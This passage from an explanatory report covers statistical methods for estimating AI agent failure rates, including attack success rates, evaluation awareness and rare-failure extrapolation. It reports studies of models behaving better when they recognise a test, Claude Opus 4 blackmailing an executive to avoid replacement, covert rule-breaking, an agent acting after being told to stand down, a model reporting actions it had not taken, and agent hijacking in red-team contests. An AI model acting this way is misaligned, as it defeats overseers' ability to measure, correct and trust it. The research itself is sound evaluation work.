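lowest share = m ÷ (M + s), highest share = (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

Here s is the weight given to prior beliefs, measured in imaginary tasks. If two of 200 logged tasks in the invented example involved pressure and s is 2, the share of such tasks is between 1.0% and 2.0%, and the corrected rate is between 2.4% and 2.7%. The formula leaves out sampling error. A Wilson interval, which includes it, puts the share between 0.3% and 3.6% and the corrected rate between 2.3% and 3.0%. With either method, the uncertainty about the weights is small compared with that about the routine failure rate.

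Surveys can help when logs are unavailable, for example before a product exists. Users can say roughly how often they work to tight deadlines, but they may misremember, and they are unlikely to know how often an agent would run into a permission limit. Expert judgement is even weaker evidence. Testers with nothing better should show the result for a range of plausible shares, as in the table above. Zhao suggests checking whether any chosen set of weights helps predict what happens in later use.

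### How often do published tests reweight?

Reweighting seems to be rare. The AISI, OpenAgentSafety and Singapore-Korea results discussed earlier are unweighted shares of runs or tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues write that reported performance for multi-agent systems is "almost always average benchmark accuracy", but they don't give a count.

Their own test is an exception. They chose the weights themselves, without a usage log, giving 20% to chemicals with one warning and 80% to those with several. The weights hardly changed the results because the test already had nearly the same mix, with one warning on two of its nine chemicals. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 30 of 90 runs, or 33.3%, and simple weighting raises that rate to 34.3%.

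*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used weights for a different purpose. It applied post-stratification to restore a benchmark's original difficulty mix after rewriting the questions had changed it. The new scores can then be compared with the old ones, but neither set reflects real use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) provides formulas for deployment-weighted scores, so the lack of reweighting is probably due more to missing usage data than to missing methods.

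A plain average is also a choice of weights, because it treats the test's own mix of scenarios as the right one. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random sets of weights on standard language benchmarks. Scores moved by up to 10% on three of them, and on one, about half the weightings reversed the order of the top two models. On another, reversals almost never happened. A ranking that stays the same under random weights is easier to trust, even though those weights aren't realistic.

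### Can attack success rates be compared?

Usage shares don't help much with deliberate attacks, because attackers concentrate on whatever works. Testers usually report an attack success rate instead, and readers compare these rates to decide which model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates describe comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

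Differences in the number of attempts often violate the condition that the quantities be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses with their own method and judged the most promising one, but they collected only one response with the rival. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is:

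1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a small Llama 2 model each plain request 50 times, with no attack, at a setting that made its answers highly random. By the same kind of count, 83% of the requests "succeeded."

Counting repeated attempts is reasonable if a real attacker could also keep trying. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, because if every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success.

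The failure rate also depends on the attacker's effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. When attackers get enough attempts, we learn very little from whether a model ever failed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some much more often than others.

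A rate can also be inaccurate because some of the requests are not really harmful. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues checked included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the set's ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without doing anything wrong. The grader's error rates also need to be the same for both models, as explained earlier.

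Two careful teams may write very different attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, contrasts 50 testers who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both teams use 50 hours, but the experts' attacks will probably be harder to resist and cover fewer kinds, so the two teams' failure rates are not comparable.

If tests share some scenarios, a statistical model may be able to adjust for differences in difficulty. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products, each tested against only some of six kinds of attack. Plain averages ranked the third-best product first because it had faced easier attacks. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each attack and the ability of each product together, recovered the correct order. Kang generated the data from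 the same kind of model used to analyze it, so the method would probably do less well on real data. Kang also required every attack to have been used on at least three products. The rates from two published tests can't be put on the same scale if the tests have no scenarios or models in common.

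## What if the agent knows it is being tested?

Reweighting corrects the mix of scenarios, but it assumes that the agent behaves in each scenario as it would in a real situation of that kind. Language models often recognise tests, and may behave more carefully when they do. Extra runs won't reveal the difference, because they are also tests. AISI named this as the main limitation of its simulated-attack test of GPT-6 Astra.

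Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It usually lowers the measured failure rate, although some kinds may raise it. Experiments show that it can change some models' behaviour a great deal, but nobody has found a reliable way to use those results to correct a failure rate.

### How do testers measure awareness?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Testers commonly have a second language model read this text and flag any remark that the situation looks like a test. The share of runs with such a remark is the rate of voiced awareness. This rate is a lower bound on how often the agent recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

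Testers can also ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by AISI in which asking the model and reading its reasoning showed opposite trends. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. However, asking may create a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

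A third method examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that scores these numbers for signs that the model is treating a prompt as a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried probes on six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a test prompt as more test-like than a real one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the scores correlated only weakly with the awareness of testing that the models expressed in writing. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was weaker than for a random direction in the activations.

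To check such detectors properly, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning in its reasoning that it was being tested. They then tried three families of detector that had no information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict which answers would contain it.

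That result comes mainly from exam-style questions. In two agent tests, the sign appeared in about 1% of runs or fewer, and in at most 6.3% even when the instructions stated that the task was an evaluation. On one of those tests, the original model had voiced suspicion in 13.5% of runs. The sign therefore seems to miss much of the awareness in agent tests, where testers most need to detect it.

### Splitting the runs by voiced awareness

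The simplest adjustment drops the runs with voiced awareness and uses the failure rate among the rest. Suppose the agent in the invented test voiced awareness in half of the 60 pressure runs and failed in 10% of those. The failure rate for all pressure runs, after the grader correction, is 24.4%, so the rate in the other half must satisfy:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × rate among the rest = 24.4%

This gives an estimate of 38.9% from only 30 runs. The Wilson interval is about 24% to 57%, even if we treat the runs as independent and the grader correction as exact.

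The effect on the overall rate depends on how common pressure situations are in real use. If they make up 10% of use, the adjustment raises the overall rate from 4.4% to 5.9%. If they make up 1%, it raises the rate only from 2.4% to 2.6%. These figures assume that awareness of being tested had no effect on the routine runs.

The 38.9% is too low if the agent also knew it was being tested in some of the 30 runs where it didn't say so. Suppose it knew in ten of those runs and failed in 10% of the ten. The other 20 runs would then contain about 10.7 failures, a rate of 53.3%.

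The 38.9% estimate could also be too high for real use, because models sometimes suspect a test there too. Donnelly and colleagues report that the original Qwen3.5-27B voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated on 9.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of those users were probably testing the chatbot. If the invented agent suspected a test in 10% of real pressure situations, and was as careful in those as when it suspected a test during the safety test, its failure rate would be 36.0% instead of 38.9%.

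Some researchers check their results by dropping runs in which the model voices awareness of being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared hints given to models in the user's message with hints given through a tool. Models voiced awareness more often when the hint came from the user, which might have explained the difference between the two. But the difference remained without those runs, and for one model, Kimi K2.6, it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. According to the paper, grader errors and selection effects could still affect this result, since the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways.

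### Why the split can mislead

The two groups of runs differ in more than awareness, a problem statisticians call confounding. An implausible scenario can make an agent suspicious and also make it behave oddly for other reasons, such as contradictory instructions.

In the invented test, the six pressure scenarios had 7, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 flags. Suppose the agent voiced awareness of being tested in every run of the scenarios with 2, 1 and 0 flags, and never in those with 7, 4 and 0. The flagged rates would be 3 in 30 (10%) for aware runs and 11 in 30 (37%) for the others, even if awareness had no effect. The whole gap could come from the tasks, wording or temptations in those scenarios.

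Dropping the runs where the agent knows it is being tested also changes the mix of scenarios, which can bias the remaining failure rate in either direction. Agents may be most suspicious when the temptation is blatant. If they are also most likely to fail then, the remaining runs come from milder scenarios and the rate is too low. But an agent might treat an absurd story as a game and play along. In that case, the full set of runs overstates the failure rate, and dropping the aware runs makes it more accurate.

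The agent's belief about what is being tested may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates runs in which a model thought it was in a skills test from runs in which it thought it was in a safety test, and links the first kind to compliance with the request. An agent that thinks it is in a skills test may therefore fail a safety test more often than it would in real use. If so, dropping those runs would lower the measured failure rate.

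Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same scenario removes the differences between scenarios. The best-known comparison, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), comes close to this. Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

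The gap is large, and implausible scenarios can't easily explain it, since both groups of runs faced the same dilemma. But the model's answer about whether it was being tested was not randomly assigned. Cautious reasoning may have led it both to suspect a test and to refuse, while in runs already heading towards blackmail it may have been more likely to treat the threat as real. The researchers' question could also have changed how the model behaved. The 55% therefore can't be used as a corrected blackmail rate, but the split is good evidence that behaviour can differ greatly between runs where the model says it is being tested and runs where it says the situation is real.

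### Changing awareness and watching behaviour

A stronger design changes the agent's awareness of being tested and keeps the task the same. If the researchers decide which runs get the change, any difference in behaviour must come from that change. The difference may still not come from awareness alone, because the change can affect the model in other ways.

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 313 harmful requests under eight conditions with more or fewer hints of a test, and collected 42,568 answers. Models tended to give more safe answers in conditions where they recognised the test more often. To test whether recognition was the cause, the researchers then started each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that it was under evaluation. The share of safe answers rose by 33% on average, and for QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%.

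These figures come from refusals of harmful requests, so they may not apply to agents that work through long tasks. A fixed opening statement is more forceful than a passing suspicion, and it may work partly as a reminder to be careful. *Value Leakage* (2026) used both designs to measure how far models' own values slant their answers. Runs in which the model voiced awareness of being tested were somewhat less slanted than the others, but a note in the prompt announcing an evaluation of the model's behaviour greatly reduced the slant. Testing with an explicit notice could therefore overstate the effect of ordinary suspicion.

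Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models in agent-like settings. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, so the researchers added or removed such remarks and let the models continue. Adding the remarks made covert actions rarer, and removing them made covert actions more common. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated explained part of the drop after training.

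Other experiments have found little or no effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing voiced awareness changed open reasoning models' answers only slightly, if at all. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering, which changes a model's activations, to suppress awareness in two models. Neither model then showed more self-preservation, although we would expect an increase if awareness had been hiding it.

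That study could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest awareness rate in the sample (42.6%) and a low self-preservation rate (12.7%). The low rate might be genuine, or the awareness might have caused it. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outside testers usually can't try it on commercial models.

Developers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Other results changed little. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might therefore be more willing to help with misuse after deployment than it was in tests.

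Another explanation from Anthropic is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, and that it might do this with real users as well. Steering would then remove a safeguard that works in real use, and the failure rate under steering would be too high. But Mowshowitz notes that steering mostly reduced voiced awareness and had much less effect on unvoiced awareness. If some awareness remained and still restrained the model, the failure rate under steering would be too low.

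Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that the first concern is realistic. They found 5,000 internal units whose activity changes when a model writes about being tested, and held each at its usual level. The rate at which models wrote about being tested fell to at most 1.4%, from starting rates of 12.6% to 51.8% depending on the model and test.

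In QwQ-32B, refusals fell too, even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test. The written remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half of the fall came from a part of the same units' output that directly supports refusal. A tester who saw only the fall in refusals would have attributed far too much of it to awareness.

QwQ-32B is also the model whose safe answers rose from 9% to 98% in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible, because a forced statement at the start of the reasoning can strongly affect what follows while the model's unprompted remarks have little effect. But they lead to very different estimates of how much awareness matters, and neither shows which estimate a correction should use.

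### Making the test more realistic

Instead of correcting for awareness, testers can try to prevent it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, worked with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and the computer systems that the tested model interacts with. Their main method improves each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it:

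1. The auditor writes four versions of its next action.
2. A separate copy of the tested model criticises each version, and the auditor revises it, twice over.
3. A copy of the tested model compares the results in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. The table gives the results for 149 scenarios:

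| Tested model | Picked the original test | Picked the refined test | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Voiced awareness fell for all four models, although it was already very low for GPT-5.5. The models could still usually distinguish the tests from real use, so some of the bias probably remains in the refined tests.

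The method also changed what happened in the scenarios, so the rise in misbehaviour may not equal the amount that was hidden by the models' awareness of being tested. Harmful requests became less obvious and built up more slowly, there was less pressure to act, and the tests were longer. Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harm that looked like routine work, and Opus 4.8 had more opportunities to report actions it had not taken.

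The same changes explain much of the fall for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, it monitored a power station and could alert the regulator about pollution. In the original version, a false report was about to go out and its superiors told it to stand down, but it sent a second alert anyway. In the refined version, the station had not broken any emissions limit, a manager was reachable and nobody told it to stand down. It sent one authorised alert and left the remaining decisions to management. In a few other refined tests, the risky situation never arose.

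Making a test more realistic can therefore raise or lower the measured failure rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to almost zero. The new rate may well be closer to the rate in real use, but the difference between the two rates does not measure how much the agents' awareness of being tested biased the old one.

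A second method runs the tested model inside software that people use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the share of tests that Sonnet 4.6 picked as more realistic from 9% to 21%. The gains for three of the other four models were not statistically significant, and the models voiced awareness of being tested about as often as before. Even when the auditor re-created ordinary coding tasks from real sessions, neither method alone raised the share picked as more realistic to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These tasks were harmless, so something else about the simulation still made it recognizable.

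Grading errors add more uncertainty. One of the researchers rated voiced awareness in 65 transcripts on a ten-point scale. The average of two language-model graders, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a correlation of 0.80 with these ratings and differed from them by 1.45 points on average. An older grader, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.25. All 65 transcripts came from those that at least one grader had flagged, so the check can't measure how often every grader missed awareness.

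Nobody checked the misbehaviour scores against human ratings. The two graders disagreed most about whether a model had wrongly put a user's wishes above the operator's instructions. In the refined tests of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 scores of 5 or more, while Opus 5 never scored above 4. With disagreements that large, a small change in the average score could reflect the choice of grader.

### Why is there no standard correction?

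The bias from awareness has a simple formula:

bias = share of aware runs × (failure rate when aware − failure rate when unaware)

If the agent in the invented test recognised the test only in the runs where it said so, and this awareness caused the whole difference in failure rates, the bias for pressure scenarios would be 0.5 × (10% − 38.9%), or −14.4 points. If it also recognised the test in ten other runs without saying so, the bias would be −28.9 points. The grader correction has a similar form. Testers can measure a grader's errors by having people label some of the runs, but human labels can't establish whether a model silently recognised a test.

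Even developers, who have the best access, struggle to measure how often a model is aware that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found more voiced awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while Petri's results showed the opposite, which Anthropic believed was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports significant rates of awareness in the related model Mythos 5 and says that the model does not always voice it.

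The effect of awareness on behaviour is no easier to estimate. In the experiments above, it ranged from no change to a near-total one, and Donnelly and colleagues cite steering work in which even the direction of the effect varied between models. A correction factor measured on one model or kind of failure could therefore make the estimate for another worse.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. Testers who do publish a rate should give the share of runs with voiced awareness and the failure rates with and without it, so that readers can see how much the overall rate depends on those runs. In the invented test, the failure rate for pressure scenarios stays at 24.4%, but awareness probably makes it too low by an unknown amount.

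## How are failures estimated that are too rare to appear in the test?

All the corrections so far start from failures the testers saw. Suppose the invented test also checked for something far more serious, such as the agent deleting a company's backups, and this never happened in the 120 runs. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at 2.5%. If customers run the agent a million times, a rate below that limit could mean anywhere from no deletions to almost 25,000.

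*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply would give about one a day if it answered a million queries daily. Testers would need about three million runs without a harmful reply to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers the gap between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. Showing 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

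Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each run than whether it failed, or to make the failure more common under controlled conditions. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from single replies to a prompt, not from agents working through a scenario.

### Extending the line from the riskiest prompts

A model that answers a prompt safely once may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to it. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

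Tail extrapolation uses these small probabilities to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in five steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's failure probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many replies and counting failures.
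3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose that for a set of 1,000 prompts, the line gives a failure probability p of 0.01% at the riskiest 1 in 100 and 0.1% at the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Between those points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, so the forecast is 0.56% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

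Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide class of distributions, the upper tail is close to straight on this kind of plot. But a model's scores may not belong to that class, and the top ten scores of a small test may not lie far enough into the tail, so researchers have to check the forecasts against larger samples.

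Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tried them on Claude models. In most of these tests, they defined a failure as the model producing one specific sentence of harmful information, because the probability of a specific sentence takes little compute to calculate. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

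Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for tail extrapolation.

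The forecasts were much more accurate when the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the reply. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Failure probabilities were much larger in this test, which probably made them easier to forecast.

The highest failure probability is not itself a failure rate, but the extended line also gives the chance of at least one failure in deployment:

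chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts of it were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method would not help with the invented test. With only 12 scenarios, the ten highest scores would be nearly all the scores, and ten runs of a scenario are too few to distinguish a failure probability of 1% from one of 0.001%. Jones and colleagues also didn't give error bars for their forecasts or try deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test.

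### When the test misses a kind of failure

Tail extrapolation assumes that the riskiest prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, examine what happens when this is false. They split the forecast error for the riskiest prompt into three parts:

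forecast − actual score = ranking noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds

Ranking noise arises because the method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a 1-in-1,001 case, although it may be rarer or more common. On a logarithmic scale it is rarer on average, so the fitted line usually gives forecasts that are too high. Curvature error arises when the tail isn't straight, and it can make the forecast too high or too low.

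The forecast will be too low if the test misses a dangerous kind of prompt. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The line then describes only the other prompts. If the model's behaviour on those is a poor guide to its behaviour on the dangerous kind, no formula can estimate the missing risk from the test results.

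Forecasts can also be too low with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest such probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts was too low by a factor of about 63 for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer underestimates partly because they generated each topic's prompts with a single set of instructions, which probably made the prompts more alike than those from real users.

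The researchers propose retraining the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They have to restrict the adjustments because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained without a restriction and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

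One experiment tested this method on a small language model told to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The method's training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which reduces the typical error by a factor of about 8. Ordinary training to reduce the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

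In a second experiment, a small agent moved through a grid and had to avoid traps that appeared in about 0.15% of layouts. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as when the researchers simply trained the agent to perform better. On the toxic prompts, early attempts with the main method ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

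This remedy works for rare kinds of prompt that the developer can include in training. Schwarzer and Niekum's new sets of test prompts were all of the kinds they had trained on, so the results don't show that the remedy helps with a danger nobody has thought of. They also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. The forecast applies to the retrained model, so an outside tester can't use the method to estimate the risk of a model already on sale.

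### Making the failure common and working back

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and temporarily make the model less safe. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This is the importance weighting described earlier, applied to replies instead of scenarios. Their method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

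*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) mixes a model's word probabilities with those of a version that has lost most of its ability to refuse. It measures how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, then extends the trend back to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer replies, the method matched plain sampling at separating requests that the original model sometimes obeyed from requests it never obeyed in 100,000 replies. The method therefore ranks requests well, but its estimated rates could still be wrong.

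A commenter on their post gave an example of how the method can fail. Suppose the unsafe version insults people only by calling them a "numbskull", while the original uses "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Mixing in the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so extrapolating the trend back to the original gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

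*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method that builds on both of these. ALE is designed for a model that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to make a failure rarer. In one example, the model should compare two secret codes with a function that always takes the same time, because the time an ordinary comparison takes can leak information about the code. The original and fine-tuned models typically show no failures in 2,000 attempts each, so the test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

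ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities:

log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] + constant

Here α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the model before fine-tuning. Larger values push the model further in the unsafe direction. The method then has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Raise α until the failure becomes common.
2. **Locate.** Sample replies at a range of α values without grading them, usually 128 at each, and measure how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. Use this to choose a value of α where the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising in a straight line.
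3. **Estimate.** Sample and grade 1,024 new replies at that value. Their failure rate gives one point on the line, and the word probabilities of the failed replies give its slope.

The final calculation follows the line back to the model of interest:

estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance in α)

For the code comparison, the chosen α was 4.5, where 124 of the 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5, for illustration, the estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would more than halve that estimate, so a small error in the slope matters a lot over this distance.

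Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. ALE estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. It needed about 3,600 replies for each short coding case, including ungraded replies, while one of the direct counts took 200,192. ALE's worst underestimate was about 1 failure in 100,000, compared with 8 in 100,000 by direct count. Its worst overestimate was about 2%, compared with 0.4% by direct count.

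The figure of 37 out of 41 somewhat overstates ALE's accuracy. It includes only cases where the direct count found at least five failures. ALE also gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified replies fail. Without this rule, two further estimates would have been about 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after making the direct counts for those two.

Grading is also harder to trust at such low rates. All 8 failures in the count of 100,000 came from programs that loaded a file safely but didn't handle an error as the test required. None of them showed the security flaw the test was meant to detect.

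ALE requires the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, which developers have but outside testers can usually get only for open models. Reichherzer and colleagues tried it only on versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote short pieces of code from fixed prompts. A rate for one prompt may not apply to another, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To estimate a rate in real use, testers would have to repeat the measurement on many prompts and extrapolate across them, which has all the problems of tail extrapolation.

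### Why two earlier methods gave rates that were too low

Methods that make rare events easier to measure can give consistent but wrong estimates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for estimating how often an agent completes a very hard task. The rare event here was success, but if the task is a cyberattack, underestimating the success rate means underestimating the danger.

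The milestone method divides a task into steps and multiplies the success rates:

task success rate = rate for step 1 × rate for step 2 × …

Testers can measure the agent's success rate on each step separately, starting it from a point where the earlier steps are complete, and then multiply the rates. If a task has two steps and the agent completes each 10% of the time, its success rate on the whole task is 1%. With 100 attempts at each step, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 200 attempts at the whole task.

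The bias comes from requiring every step in a fixed order. An agent that skips a step or finds another route can still finish the task, but the formula leaves those successes out. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks with agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When they counted a success only if the agent completed every step in order, the measured rate fell outside the method's confidence interval for just one task. When they judged only the final answer, the estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven. On a problem about volumes of freon, the method estimated a 56% success rate, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time.

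The same thing could happen with safety failures. Multiplying the share of runs that reach the risk by the failure rate among those runs is valid, because a run can't fail without reaching the risk. But if testers assume that a leak requires the agent to open a certain folder, copy a file and email it, they will miss an agent that pastes the contents into a chat.

Expert best-of-N uses human help instead. At each step, the agent produces several possible actions, which the testers rank by how likely the model was to choose them. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. To account for this help, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)), where i is the chosen action's position on the list.

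That factor is ½ even when the expert picks the model's most likely action, so every easy step halves the estimate. In one simple task, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, for a total of eight submissions. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4% because it halved the estimate eight times. On the freon problem, the method estimated 0.2%. The correct weight would depend on how likely the agent was to make progress without help, which can't be determined from an action's position on a list.

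### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they keep fixed, and this largely determines which failures they miss:

| Method | What stays fixed | Access needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | The model and the source of prompts | Word probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Often somewhat high, but too low if the test misses a dangerous kind of prompt |
| Training for predictable failures | The source of prompts and the forecasting method | Ability to retrain the model | Smaller on kinds of prompt used in training, unknown on others |
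| Weighting replies from an unsafe version | The prompt and the definition of failure | The model's activations and word probabilities | Usually too low if the unsafe version fails in different ways |
| ALE | The prompt and the definition of failure | Word probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Either way, and too high if measured where nearly every reply fails |
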